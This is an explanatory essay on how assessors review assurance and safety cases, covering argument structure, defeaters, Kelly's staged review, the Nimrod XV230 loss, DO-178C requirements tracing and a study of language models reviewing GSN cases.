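# Assessing the soundness and strength of an assurance case

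## What an assurance case is and what an assessment must establish

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, it is usually called a safety case, but the same form of argument applies to security or software correctness. The system's developers normally write the case. Assessors, who may work for a regulator, a customer or an independent firm, then review it and decide whether to accept the system.

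The practice grew largely out of British industry. Nuclear engineers in the UK have written safety cases for reactor designs since the 1950s. In the late 1970s, some found no good way to fit computers into these cases and began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) reports that reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade, though this comparison doesn't show how much of the fall the safety cases caused. The US Food and Drug Administration now requires a safety case for infusion pumps. Researchers have also begun to apply the methods to AI, as in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

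No assurance case is a proof, because nobody can examine every situation that a system will meet. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, considers justified belief the realistic aim. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), he describes assurance as finding trustworthy reasons to believe claims about a system when only an omniscient observer could know whether those claims are true.

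### A small example

Unreachable code is code that no input can cause a program to run. A typical example is a debugging routine that the developers disabled before delivery. Experience shows that a fault can make such code reachable again, with unpredictable results. Suppose the developers of an aircraft program claim that it contains no unreachable code.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, build a case for this claim from two kinds of evidence. One is testing: engineers run the program on tests that they derive from its requirements, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise (the coverage). The other is static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. In their story the tests fall a little short of the coverage the developers wanted, and the developers add static analysis to make up for it. The case looks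 like this:

- Top claim: the program contains no unreachable code.
  - Subclaim: as far as testing can show, there is no unreachable code.
    - Evidence: the test results and the coverage figures.
  - Subclaim: as far as static analysis can show, there is no unreachable code.
    - Evidence: the report from the analysis tool.
  - Sideclaim: testing and static analysis together are enough.

A claim is a statement that is true or false. A subclaim is a claim that supports another, and the top claim is the one that the whole case exists to support. (In a full safety case for an aircraft, the claim about unreachable code would itself be a subclaim, many levels down.)

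The argument builds up to the top claim through two kinds of steps. A reasoning step supports a claim with subclaims, such as the step here from the two subclaims to the top claim. An evidential step supports a claim directly with evidence, such as the step from the test results to the testing subclaim. An assessor can check a reasoning step by logic alone but has to weigh the evidence in an evidential step.

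A sideclaim gives the conditions under which a step is justified. Logically it is another premise that must be true, like the subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby treat it separately because such conditions are often the main source of the remaining doubt. Evidential steps can have sideclaims too. One for the testing evidence might be that the engineers measured coverage on the executable code that the aircraft's computer runs rather than the source code.

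Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the case needs both subclaims to be true, because each method removes some worries about the top claim and leaves others. A reader who distrusts the tests therefore cannot rely on the analysis alone.

A step is deductive if its claim must be true when its subclaims are, and inductive if the subclaims only make the claim likely. The reasoning step above is deductive with the sideclaim in place. Without it, the delivered program could include a bought-in library that neither the tests nor the analysis tool covered, and both subclaims could be true even though the library contained unreachable code.

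Real cases contain hundreds of such steps, and practitioners usually draw them as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the 1990s, claims appear as "goals", the reasoning that connects them as "strategies" and evidence as "solutions". Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, has similar elements but puts more emphasis on the written justification for each step.

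### How a case differs from compliance with a standard

Engineers assured critical systems long before anyone wrote assurance cases, and many still do it by following a standard. DO-178C, the guideline for software on civil aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and a developer complies by producing evidence for each. It does not contain an argument from that evidence to the conclusion that the software is fit to fly. Rushby presumes that some such argument guided the committee that wrote it, but the committee did not write the argument down.

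Rushby illustrates this by trying to recover the argument behind one short part of DO-178C, on the review of a program's high-level requirements. The review is evidently meant to establish that these correctly represent the requirements of the wider system. Two of the objectives together establish this by requiring that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the software requirements, and that nothing extraneous has been added. A reader has to guess what the other five objectives are for. One is that the requirements be verifiable, and he guesses that this raises confidence that the engineers could carry out the two main checks properly.

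An implicit argument does little harm while new systems resemble old ones. Airliners have an excellent safety record, and in 2015 Rushby wrote that investigators had traced no serious incident to faulty software, as opposed to faulty software requirements. New techniques are harder to justify. DO-178C lets developers use an alternative method if they supply a rationale, but it is hard to show that the alternative achieves the same purpose as the original method when that purpose was never stated.

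In an assurance case, the developer chooses the evidence and has to explain why it is enough. In the small example, complying with a standard might mean handing over the coverage figures. With an assurance case, the developer must also explain why those figures are relevant to unreachable code and what the static analysis contributes. Rushby's largest concern about this freedom is that a one-off case will get far fewer reviewers than a standard that a whole industry has debated.

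### The Nimrod

The best-known example of a case that people accepted but should have rejected is the March 2005 safety case for the Royal Air Force's fleet of Nimrod aircraft. About a year and a half later, on 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel, most likely an overflow from air-to-air refuelling, had collected in a bay next to a very hot duct and ignited. The bay had no fire suppression system.

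Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The executive summary, which also circulates as the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, goes through the failures party by party:

- BAE Systems, which carried out the first two phases of the work, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of them was Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct. At the handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task.
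- The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later rated H73 as "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

All this rested on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, and that very few of the staff at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed. He still regards safety cases as invaluable, but he wanted to rename them "risk cases" to remind their authors to manage risk rather than assume safety.

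Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This counterfactual is plausible because H73 was already on the list of hazards, so nobody needed to discover anything new. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites the accident to support the view that safety cases are crucial to safety, but only if people use them effectively. One accident seems to me too little evidence that safety cases are crucial, but good evidence that they depend on effective use.

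Rushby treats the Nimrod case as malpractice, essentially a failure to disclose known hazards, and his method assumes that managers will prevent such failures. Malpractice fairly describes BAE's conduct at the handover. It describes the reviewers' conduct less well, because anyone who read the reports could have seen the gaps. The claim that an aircraft is safe cannot follow from subclaims about its hazards when four in ten of those hazards are still open.

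### Two kinds of uncertainty

A system with a good assurance case can still fail, for two reasons. The first is chance in the world, called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a sensor may break during a mission. Engineers can measure how often this happens and design for it, and regulators accept some mishaps as long as the severe ones are rare enough. The second reason is that the argument or its evidence may be wrong. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what people know about the world. Rushby assigns assessment to this second source of uncertainty because it is the one that developers and assessors can do something about.

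Confidence here means an assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus that probability. For example, an assessor might be 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, which leaves 5% doubt. The program either contains unreachable code or it does not, so the 95% describes the assessor's state of knowledge rather than any randomness in the program.

A claim can also be about chance. "The shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand" is a claim about a frequency, but it is still either true or false, and an assessor's doubt about whether it is true is different from the failure rate in the claim. Confusing the two can be disastrous, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Engineers had serious concerns about the O-ring seals at low temperatures, while managers relied on numerical risk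 estimates that made too little allowance for unknowns.

### What the assessor has to settle

An assessment must establish whether the reasoning holds, whether the evidence suffices, whether the developers have answered the serious objections, and how strong the result is.

A deductive reasoning step either holds or does not. In the small example, the assessor supposes that both subclaims and the sideclaim are true, then tries to describe a program that still contains unreachable code. A single such program shows that the step fails, however good the test results are. If there is none, the step holds, and more evidence cannot strengthen it. Inductive steps cannot be tested this conclusively, which is the main reason Rushby wants every reasoning step to be deductive.

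Evidence can support a subclaim more or less strongly. More thorough tests give the testing subclaim better support, but no amount of testing makes it certain. The assessor therefore decides whether to accept a subclaim by comparing the weight of its evidence with a threshold. If the evidence passes, the assessor treats the subclaim as a fact in the rest of the argument. An argument is sound when all its reasoning steps hold and all its evidence passes the threshold set for it.

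A defeater is a specific reason for thinking that a claim is false or that a step fails. In the small example, the uncovered library is a defeater, and so is a suspicion that the coverage tool miscounts. Assessors have to look for defeaters deliberately, because people who have built a case tend to notice what confirms it. Developers can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the system or the case. Some defeaters remain as residual doubts, where the developers have examined the risk and accepted it.

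Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and Rushby have developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing cases. It requires the justification to be indefeasible, which means that no credible new information would change the verdict. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) do not take this to require certainty, because a case can be indefeasible with residual doubts if people know about them and have made a conscious decision on each. A case is not indefeasible if it contains a doubt that nobody has found, or one that somebody found and then ignored, as happened with much of the Nimrod's hazard list.

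Strength is how much evidential support a sound argument has, meaning how high the thresholds its evidence passed were. Soundness has no degrees, so two sound cases can differ greatly in strength. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with test coverage. Suppose the developers first test to MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), then settle for the easier criterion of branch coverage and lower the threshold to match. For a decision of the form "if A and B", branch coverage needs only two tests, one where the decision is true and one where it is false. MC/DC needs three, because the tests must also show that A and B can each change the outcome alone. The case is still sound after the switch, because its reasoning steps are unchanged and its evidence passes the new threshold, but an assessor should be less confident in the top claim.

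This weakening can be deliberate. It saves money, and regulators allow it for systems that pose less risk, often through a scale of assurance levels that set how much effort each system requires. Rushby suspects that the lowest threshold determines the strength of the whole argument. If so, the developers in the example would gain little by improving already excellent static analysis if another subclaim rested on a hasty review.

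Calling an argument "sound" therefore means little unless the assessor also reports the thresholds, because nearly any evidence would pass if they were low enough. Rushby rules out the extreme case by treating a subclaim with only token evidence as if it were missing, which makes the argument unsound. People must still judge whether evidence is token or merely weak.

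## Organising the review: scope, order of work, reviewers and tools

The amount of evidence an assurance case needs depends on what the assessment is for. A test report that justifies another month of development may be far too weak to justify carrying passengers. Reviewers therefore have some decisions to make before they look at the argument.

### What to settle before reading the argument

*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), published by the British professional network the Safety-Critical Systems Club, lists the decisions that an assurance case can inform, from accepting a design concept to deploying, changing or retiring the system. Reviewers need to know which decision they are advising on, because it determines how serious a gap is. Early in a project, for example, many claims have no evidence yet. These "aspirational" claims are acceptable in a case that only has to show a workable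 plan for getting the evidence, but each one is a defect in a case for deployment.

The reviewers also need to know the property being claimed and the criterion for accepting it. SCSC asks for criteria for both the system's performance and people's confidence in that performance. For a reactor's shutdown system, the criterion might be fewer than one failure in a thousand demands, with 95% confidence. However, SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2018), the manual for Goal Structuring Notation, allows the word "safe" in the top claim to stay undefined, on the grounds that the argument underneath gives the word its meaning. This is convenient for authors, but it lets the developers choose the criterion along with the argument. Reviewers can avoid this by writing down the criterion before they start reading.

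An assurance case sometimes has the wrong top claim. In one of SCSC's examples, the top claim is "Interlocks fitted to machinery", but the real objective is to reduce the risk from a hazard. Even a flawless case for that claim could leave open whether the interlocks reduce the risk enough.

A case also applies only to a particular system in a particular setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote, requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Reviewers should therefore know the system's exact version, its boundary and how people will use it. In the unreachable-code example, the boundary determines whether the bought-in library is part of the program. If it is, the reviewers know from the start to look for tests of the library. Authors can also define the setting too narrowly, as in SCSC's mock example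 of a system that is safe on Tuesdays.

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, point out that new regulations, new safety evidence and design changes can challenge a case while the system is in service. The reviewers should therefore agree on the events that would reopen the case, rather than rely on an expiry date alone. For hardware, these events include ageing, which Haddon-Cave (2017) says the military safety cases of the Nimrod's time ignored.

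For the aircraft program, the reviewers' notes might look like this:

- Decision: whether to install release 4 on aircraft in service.
- Claim and criterion: release 4 contains no unreachable code, with at least 95% coverage in testing and no unexplained warnings from static analysis.
- System and environment: the executable file, including bought-in libraries, on the airline's current flight computer.
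- Validity: until someone changes the program, the compiler or the computer.

### Kelly's staged procedure

In 2007, Tim Kelly published a step-by-step procedure for reviewing GSN arguments. The version in SCSC's standard has four stages, followed by an audit of the evidence. The stages get harder, and each depends on the ones before it. If a stage goes badly, SCSC advises reviewers to consider stopping there. Otherwise they may criticise an argument as weak when its author has merely explained it poorly.

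The first stage is argument comprehension, in which the reviewer finds the claims, evidence and assumptions and works out what supports what. If the case is in ordinary prose, this can mean marking it up with coloured highlighters and then redrawing it as a diagram. Trying to draw the diagram is a good test of whether the reviewer has understood the argument, and it exposes documents that collect reports without connecting them to a conclusion. Reviewers often have to dig the argument out of the documents, which SCSC calls "industrial archaeology", and whole rounds of comments can then be about presentation instead of substance.

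The next step is to check that the argument is well formed, which concerns only its structure. These checks catch circular arguments, claims with no supporting argument or evidence, evidence that supports no claim, and fragments that do not connect to the rest. In the unreachable-code case, a reviewer would notice at this stage if the coverage figures were in an appendix and no claim cited them. Software can do part of this checking because it requires no knowledge of aircraft.

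At the third stage, expressive sufficiency, the reviewer asks whether the author has explained enough for a reader to judge the argument. A common fault is a missing step in the reasoning. In SCSC's example of a factory press, the claim that the press is acceptably safe rests directly on the claim that a safety cage surrounds its belts. The author has left out the intermediate claim about the hazard of operators catching their hands in the drive machinery. Ambiguous wording is another fault. SCSC counts at least five readings of "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", and warns that "software" can mean one application in one claim and an entire embedded system in another.

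The fourth stage, argument criticism and defeat, takes the most expertise. The reviewer asks whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough to support the conclusion. SCSC lists six attributes to check, and each could go wrong in the unreachable-code case:

| Attribute | What the reviewer asks | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support extend to the whole claim? | Nobody tested the bought-in library |
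| Dependency | Are the different kinds of evidence independent? | The tests and the analysis tool use the same incomplete list of files |
| Definition | Is the claim too narrow or too loose? | The claim holds for only one setting of the program |
| Directness | Does the evidence address the claim itself? | The developers offer a certificate for their coding process |
| Relevance | Is the evidence about this system? | The test results come from an earlier release |
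| Robustness | Could a small change in the evidence overturn the claim? | The coverage only just reaches the target |

Judging robustness takes care, because a narrow pass on a deliberately pessimistic analysis can be more persuasive than a comfortable pass on an optimistic one. At this stage the reviewers also look for defeaters, including facts that the author left out. SCSC recommends that in their feedback they say exactly what is wrong. An author can act on "lack of coverage" but can't do much about "insufficient argument".

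Reviewers then audit the evidence, checking that each item exists and shows what it is cited to show. If the case includes a claim that engineers have closed every hazard in the hazard log, a reviewer opens the log to check. Reviewers also judge how far to trust each item by considering how many mistakes it contains, who checked it, and whether anyone has assessed the tool that produced it.

It makes sense to look at a few pieces of evidence early, before spending weeks on the argument, because the Nimrod's reviewers failed to make this kind of check. Haddon-Cave also criticises audits that looked only at process, since an auditor who checks only process can confirm that a log exists without reading it.

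SCSC advises against leaving the whole review until just before the system enters service, because problems are best found early. A regulator will often refuse to approve a half-finished argument, but may be willing to confirm that it has no serious flaws so far.

### Putting the argument into simple form

Reviewers can make the later stages easier by first tidying the argument. Rushby recommends converting it to what he calls simple form, in which each step rests either on subclaims or on evidence, but never on a mixture. Suppose the developers had written the unreachable-code case like this:

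- Top claim: the program contains no unreachable code.
  - Subclaim: as far as static analysis can show, there is no unreachable code.
    - Evidence: the report from the analysis tool.
  - Evidence: the test results and the coverage figures.
  - Sideclaim: testing and static analysis together are enough.

The top step mixes a subclaim with raw test results. To convert it, the reviewer inserts a new subclaim, "as far as testing can show, there is no unreachable code", above the test results. Only subclaims now support the top claim, and the test results support the new subclaim in a separate evidential step. Bloomfield and Rushby use this version of the case.

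The conversion separates two judgements without adding any information about the program. A reviewer can judge whether the combined weight of several items of evidence is enough, whereas a claim needs every one of its subclaims to be true. In the mixed version, the test results could be an essential part of the argument or extra reassurance on top of the static analysis, so a reviewer who thought the tests were poor would not know whether to reject the step or only have less confidence in it. After the conversion, the testing subclaim fails if the tests are poor, and the top claim loses a premise it needs.

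Any argument can take this form, though the reviewer has to word the new subclaims carefully. For example, "The tests prove that there is no unreachable code" would claim too much. SCSC similarly advises that the claim directly above an item of evidence should state plainly what that item shows. Rushby wants reasoning steps to be deductive, but SCSC treats assurance arguments as generally inductive and warns reviewers against pursuing a deductive argument that they cannot get.

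### Who should review

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports a belief rather than refutes it. People who write assurance cases are especially prone to it, because their job is to find support for a claim they usually already believe. Rushby thinks the most effective remedy is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. DO-178C has a more limited safeguard, which requires a team other than the developers to produce the evidence for checks on the most critical aircraft software, such as whether the algorithms are accurate.

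A drawback of using outside reviewers for independence is that they usually know the system less well than the authors do. They can get lost where an author skips a step that seems obvious. They are also less likely to notice that something is missing from the case, because spotting omissions takes extensive knowledge of the field.

SCSC remarks that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince, which is one reason for developers to review their own cases as well. It suggests using staff who have kept some distance from the case, or people who can imagine themselves in the regulator's place. Familiarity can also reduce doubt, as 30 years of successful flying did with the Nimrod. But Haddon-Cave also lists a lack of operator input among the faults of the military safety cases, and people who fly or maintain an aircraft may know about leaks and workarounds that never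 reach a report. It would be sensible to have operators and maintainers contribute to the review and leave the verdict to outsiders.

Even a good review team may be too small to overcome confirmation bias, and a one-off case gets few reviewers. Rushby therefore proposes that each industry agree on template arguments that many experts would scrutinise and developers would adapt to their own systems. Reviewers of an individual case could then concentrate on the adaptations and the evidence. The proposal would help least with the most novel systems, because nobody has enough experience of them to write a good template.

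### What practitioners do

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. They had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, and the car industry was the most common background. One interviewer asked them all the same open questions. Two analysts labelled the transcripts independently. They agreed on 57% of the detailed labels before discussion and 97% after it, so the labelling took some interpretation.

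All 19 participants had used peer or independent review. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists, often based on a standard such as UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles. Only five described going through the argument step by step to ask whether the premises support the conclusion, which is the main task in Kelly's fourth stage. They usually contrasted this with reviews that check spelling or notation. Because the questions were open, others may have done the same without mentioning it. Still, an outsider learns little from hearing that a case has passed peer review without knowing what the reviewers did. One participant was uncomfortable with how much the field relies on peer review.

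Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of methods that calculate a number for confidence, and only two had used one on a real system. Some argued that a number with no basis is worse than no number, since engineers are used to trusting numbers. One did not want to defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator. Ten thought the results were hard to interpret. Diemert and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether a confidence of 0.82 is enough to deploy a system, and whether 0.87 would be.

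This distrust mostly does not come from experience, since eleven of the thirteen critics knew about the methods but had never tried them on real systems. Of the two people who had tried them, one was positive and the other gave no clear opinion. The interviews are therefore good evidence that practitioners distrust these methods, but weak evidence that the methods fail.

When the interviewer asked what stops people from assessing confidence, 13 participants mentioned extra work, the most common answer. Diemert and colleagues give the example of a numerical method that requires about two numbers for each node in the argument. A published industrial case has around 500 nodes, so an analyst would have to choose about 1,000 numbers. Twelve participants complained of inadequate guidance. Nine raised the problem of how to become confident in the assessment itself, which also applied to qualitative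 methods. With defeaters, for instance, nobody knows when to stop looking for more. Seven pointed to safety culture, because an assessment can turn up problems that are expensive to fix.

Fourteen participants used the results to communicate with managers and other interested parties, but only six used them to support a decision to deploy a system. If that is typical, it is unclear what decision many reviews are meant to support, which is the first question about scope.

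The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, so the counts may not represent the field. For example, Diemert has published on using defeaters in practice, and his contacts may use them more than most engineers.

The interviews also cannot show whether a structured review finds more flaws than an ordinary careful reading. Diemert and colleagues note that most empirical work on assurance cases relies on interviews and questionnaires. A proper test would give comparable teams the same cases with flaws planted in them, and have only some of the teams follow a procedure such as Kelly's. The closest evidence in the interviews is one participant's account of an organisation that had written a safety case for each release of a product. The first time it deliberately looked for reasons to doubt a case, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, and around 12 of them were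 hard to fix. Some of these findings may be due to the extra attention rather than the method.

### Software and language models as reviewers

Software can display a large case, record which parts each reviewer has examined and check the case's structure. Rushby would also like reviewers to use theorem provers, which are programs that check logical deductions. A reviewer could then suppose that a subclaim is false and see how this affects the top claim. This is possible only if the reasoning steps are deductive.

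Language models might help with the parts of a review that require reading. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the text of four GSN cases, from fields such as cars and medical devices. Each model reviewed each case against the four stages of Kelly's procedure, one stage at a time. The models received either a plain description of the stage, a description with step-by-step guidance, or a description with both guidance and a worked example of a review. Five runs of every combination produced 960 reviews.

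One of the researchers then scored all the reviews for informativeness, usefulness and coherence, which here mainly means not making things up. The scale ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). These are the averages across all three qualities:

| Model | Plain description | With guidance | With guidance and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
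| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The guidance made more difference than the choice of model, and the worked example added little. The averages look better than the usefulness scores alone. With guidance, DeepSeek-R1, the best model, scored 1.55 for usefulness on well-formedness, the stage that takes the least expertise, but between 2.7 and 3.15 on the other three stages (lower is better). Even on well-formedness, all four models sometimes missed duplicated labels in a case, which a short conventional program could list reliably.

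One case the models reviewed, for a pump that gives patients painkillers, has two different claims mistakenly labelled G3. The claim that the design mitigates overinfusion has no support, while the claim that it mitigates underinfusion does. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the overinfusion claim and suggested adding evidence such as pump test results. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged both claims as unsupported.

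In other reviews, models referred to parts of a case that did not exist or overlooked claims that the authors had left undeveloped. They also raised objections about supporting documents that the researchers had not given them. The last failure is partly due to the experiment, since a human reviewer without the documents would struggle too.

The models also rated the cases themselves, from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but they did not agree on which cases deserved the better ratings. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the result gives reviewers no reason to rely on one model's rating.

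All four models came out by mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what models can now do. A more lasting problem is that nobody had a list of the real flaws in the four cases. The scores measure how good the reviews looked to one expert, not how many flaws the models missed, which matters most in a safety review. The cases were also small. The largest had 76 elements, compared with around 500 in the industrial case that Diemert and colleagues mention.

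Until someone tests language models on assurance cases with known flaws, the safest way to use one is as an additional reviewer whose objections a person checks. A mistaken objection wastes a little time, but a real flaw could get through if reviewers assume a step is fine because the model raises no objection to it.

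## Checking the reasoning step by step

Once a case is in simple form, every reasoning step has the same logical shape. If p1 to pn are the subclaims and sideclaims, and c is the claim above them, the step asserts:

p1 and p2 and ... and pn imply c

The premises are joined only by "and". Rushby leaves out "or" because the developers are supposed to establish every premise, and "p1 or p2" would leave open which of the two is true.

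A reviewer checks a step by looking for a counterexample, a situation in which every premise is true and the claim is false. Rushby borrows an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: all roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The flowers that fade quickly might all be poppies, so the conclusion doesn't follow, even if some roses do fade quickly. Many university students accept the argument despite this flaw.

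Specialists make mistakes like this too. Greenwell and colleagues, whose study Rushby cites, found fallacies in all three of the published assurance cases they examined, and different reviewers found different ones. Software can help only with the form of an argument. A theorem prover would reject "all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is dead", but it would accept a proof that Spiderman is mortal from the premise that Spiderman is a man. Assurance cases use such simple logic that their form is rarely the difficulty. It is harder to judge whether the subclaims about a particular system imply the claim.

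*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a system that has to respond within 10 milliseconds and has three subsystems with limits of 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. The subsystems could all meet their limits, taking 9 milliseconds in total, and the response could still take 11 if passing data between them added another 2. The step from the subsystem limits to the system limit therefore needs a sideclaim that the connections add at most 1 millisecond. It also needs one that each subsystem runs only once per response.

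Some properties carry over from parts to wholes more easily than others. If no component of a program can cause a run-time exception (an error that interrupts a running program), the whole program cannot cause one either, under suitable conditions. But an aircraft with safe wheels, a safe rudder and safe wings may still be unsafe, because the parts affect one another.

*PLACIDUS* (2024) contains a step in which each subclaim rules out a different way the argument could fail. The developers claim that a system has a certain property and support this with model checking, in which software searches a mathematical model of the system for violations. The step has four subclaims: the model represents the system, the formal specification correctly expresses the property, the search found no violations, and the search procedure is sound. Without the first, for example, the model could have the property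 while the real system lacked it.

Before looking for counterexamples, a reviewer should ask what the author of the case meant by the lines in the diagram. *PLACIDUS* treats a step in GSN as a claim that the subclaims imply the claim above. Rushby points out that a GSN "strategy" often describes only how the author has divided up the argument, for instance hazard by hazard. A reviewer who finds a counterexample to such a step may be refuting something the author never asserted.

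### A requirement that nobody asked for

The DO-178C argument that Rushby tried to recover connects an aircraft's system requirements with the more detailed high-level requirements that engineers develop from them for the software. It looks like this:

- Claim: the high-level requirements correctly represent the system requirements. (They correctly specify everything that the system requirements ask for, and nothing else.)
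  - Subclaim: the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements.
  - Subclaim: the high-level requirements are traceable to the system requirements.

Suppose a high-level requirement specifies some behaviour that the system requirements don't include. The claim is then false, so if the step holds, at least one subclaim must also be false. The compliance subclaim can still be true, because it concerns only the behaviour that the system requirements specify. The traceability subclaim therefore has to exclude the extra behaviour.

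Whether it does depends on what "traceable" means. The title of the DO-178C objective suggests that every high-level requirement must have a source in the system requirements, which would exclude the extra behaviour. But the text under the title describes tracing in the other direction, from the system requirements to the high-level requirements developed from them. An engineer following that text would check each system requirement and might never look at the extra high-level requirement. Both subclaims would then be true even though the claim was false, so the step fails on this reading.

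The first reading can also fail if the engineers trace only the conditions in each requirement. For example, a system requirement might be to sound an alarm if cabin pressure falls below a limit. The high-level requirement reads: "If cabin pressure is below the limit, sound the alarm; else switch the alarm off." The condition traces back to the system requirement, but the instruction to switch the alarm off does not. That instruction could silence a warning that a smoke detector had triggered.

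The developers could repair the step by defining "traceable" to cover every action, including those under "else" and other defaults. They would then have to recheck the evidence for the subclaim, since a tool that traces only conditions would no longer be enough. Extra behaviour isn't always a mistake. Engineers sometimes add requirements for situations that the system requirements don't cover, and DO-178C has separate provisions for these "derived requirements". A full argument would need a premise about them.

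A reviewer can do all of this before seeing any evidence.

### The missing premise

A counterexample doesn't refute an inductive step, because such a step never promised certainty. Rushby's main argument for keeping inductive steps out of a finished case starts from their general form:

p1 and p2 and ... and pn suggest c

He reasons as follows:

1. Some additional premise, a, would make the step deductive: "a and p1 and ... and pn imply c". (It may combine several smaller premises, and the developers may have to adjust the original subclaims to fit.) If nobody can imagine such a premise, the step is a plain fallacy.
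2. Any doubt about the inductive step is therefore doubt about a.
3. If the developers know anything about a, it would be irresponsible not to add it to the argument.
4. If they know nothing about it, they cannot estimate how large the doubt is.

An inductive step is therefore either a careless omission or a doubt of unknown size.

The fourth point is too strong, because people can estimate how often they overlook things without knowing what they have overlooked. Suppose a company has used the same method of hazard analysis on 40 similar systems and later found a missed hazard in two of them. An assessor could reasonably estimate a chance of around 5% that the next list of hazards is incomplete. Rushby himself counts a method's historical effectiveness as evidence that a list of hazards is complete. His argument still gives developers a good reason to write "the list of hazards is complete"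 into the case, because the assessor then knows which claim the track record supports.

A missing premise is also too easy to supply. Developers can make any step deductive by adding "if the subclaims are true, so is the claim". The sideclaim in the unreachable-code example, "testing and static analysis together are enough", is not much better. An assessor worried about the bought-in library would have the same worry about the sideclaim. A more useful sideclaim would state something people can check, such as "the tests and the analysis covered every file in the release".

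Developers can also repair a step by weakening its claim, for instance to "the program, apart from its bought-in libraries, contains no unreachable code". They then have to account for the libraries in the next step up.

Premises strong enough to imply the claim may be hard to support with evidence. The developers could instead use weaker premises with excellent evidence and accept an inductive step. Rushby considers neither option satisfactory and says that the developers should change the system's design. That is good advice early in a project, but it does not help the assessor of a system that already exists. For such a system, the developers can at least state the strong premise and admit that the evidence for it is poor.

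### Why deductive steps are easier to review

In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) also argues that reviewers need to be able to check steps one at a time, because real cases can have hundreds of them and nobody can keep that many in mind at once. With deductive steps, reviewers first check that the premises of each step imply its claim, then that each claim means the same thing in the step that establishes it and the step that uses it. In the unreachable-code case, the second check would catch "the program" including the libraries in the top claim but not in the testing subclaim. If every step passes both checks, the top claim follows from the lowest subclaims.

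Rushby says that reviewers can't judge inductive steps one at a time. An author who labels a step inductive admits that it has a gap. If the author thinks the gap is insignificant, they could have labelled the step deductive. If they think another part of the case takes care of the gap, a reviewer can't judge the step by itself.

This overlooks authors who think the gap is real but small enough to accept. There is a better reason for his conclusion, shown by an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Almost no Swedes are Roman Catholics, and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. That is a good inductive argument until we learn that Peterson is a priest at the Catholic cathedral in Stockholm. Both premises are still true, but nobody should accept the conclusion.

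New information cannot undermine a deductive step, because anything that shows the conclusion is false also shows that a premise is false. A reviewer can therefore approve a deductive step on its own. To approve an inductive step, the reviewer also has to consider whether anything elsewhere in the case affects how well the premises support the conclusion.

The parts of a system may need to be judged together even when the steps of the argument are checked separately. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to proposals for separate AI safety cases for separate stages of development, such as pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of data. They argue that the stages are too interrelated. A deductive step that combined the separate cases would need a sideclaim about how the stages affect one another, so their objection becomes a question of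 whether anyone has evidence for that sideclaim.

### Provisos and unknown unknowns

The deepest objection to deductive steps comes from the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel pointed out that even simple scientific laws depend on unstated conditions, which he called provisos. For example, a metal bar's change in length is proportional to its change in temperature, but not if the bar is in a rigid casing or someone is hammering one end flat. A physicist can add these conditions to the law, but others will always remain unstated.

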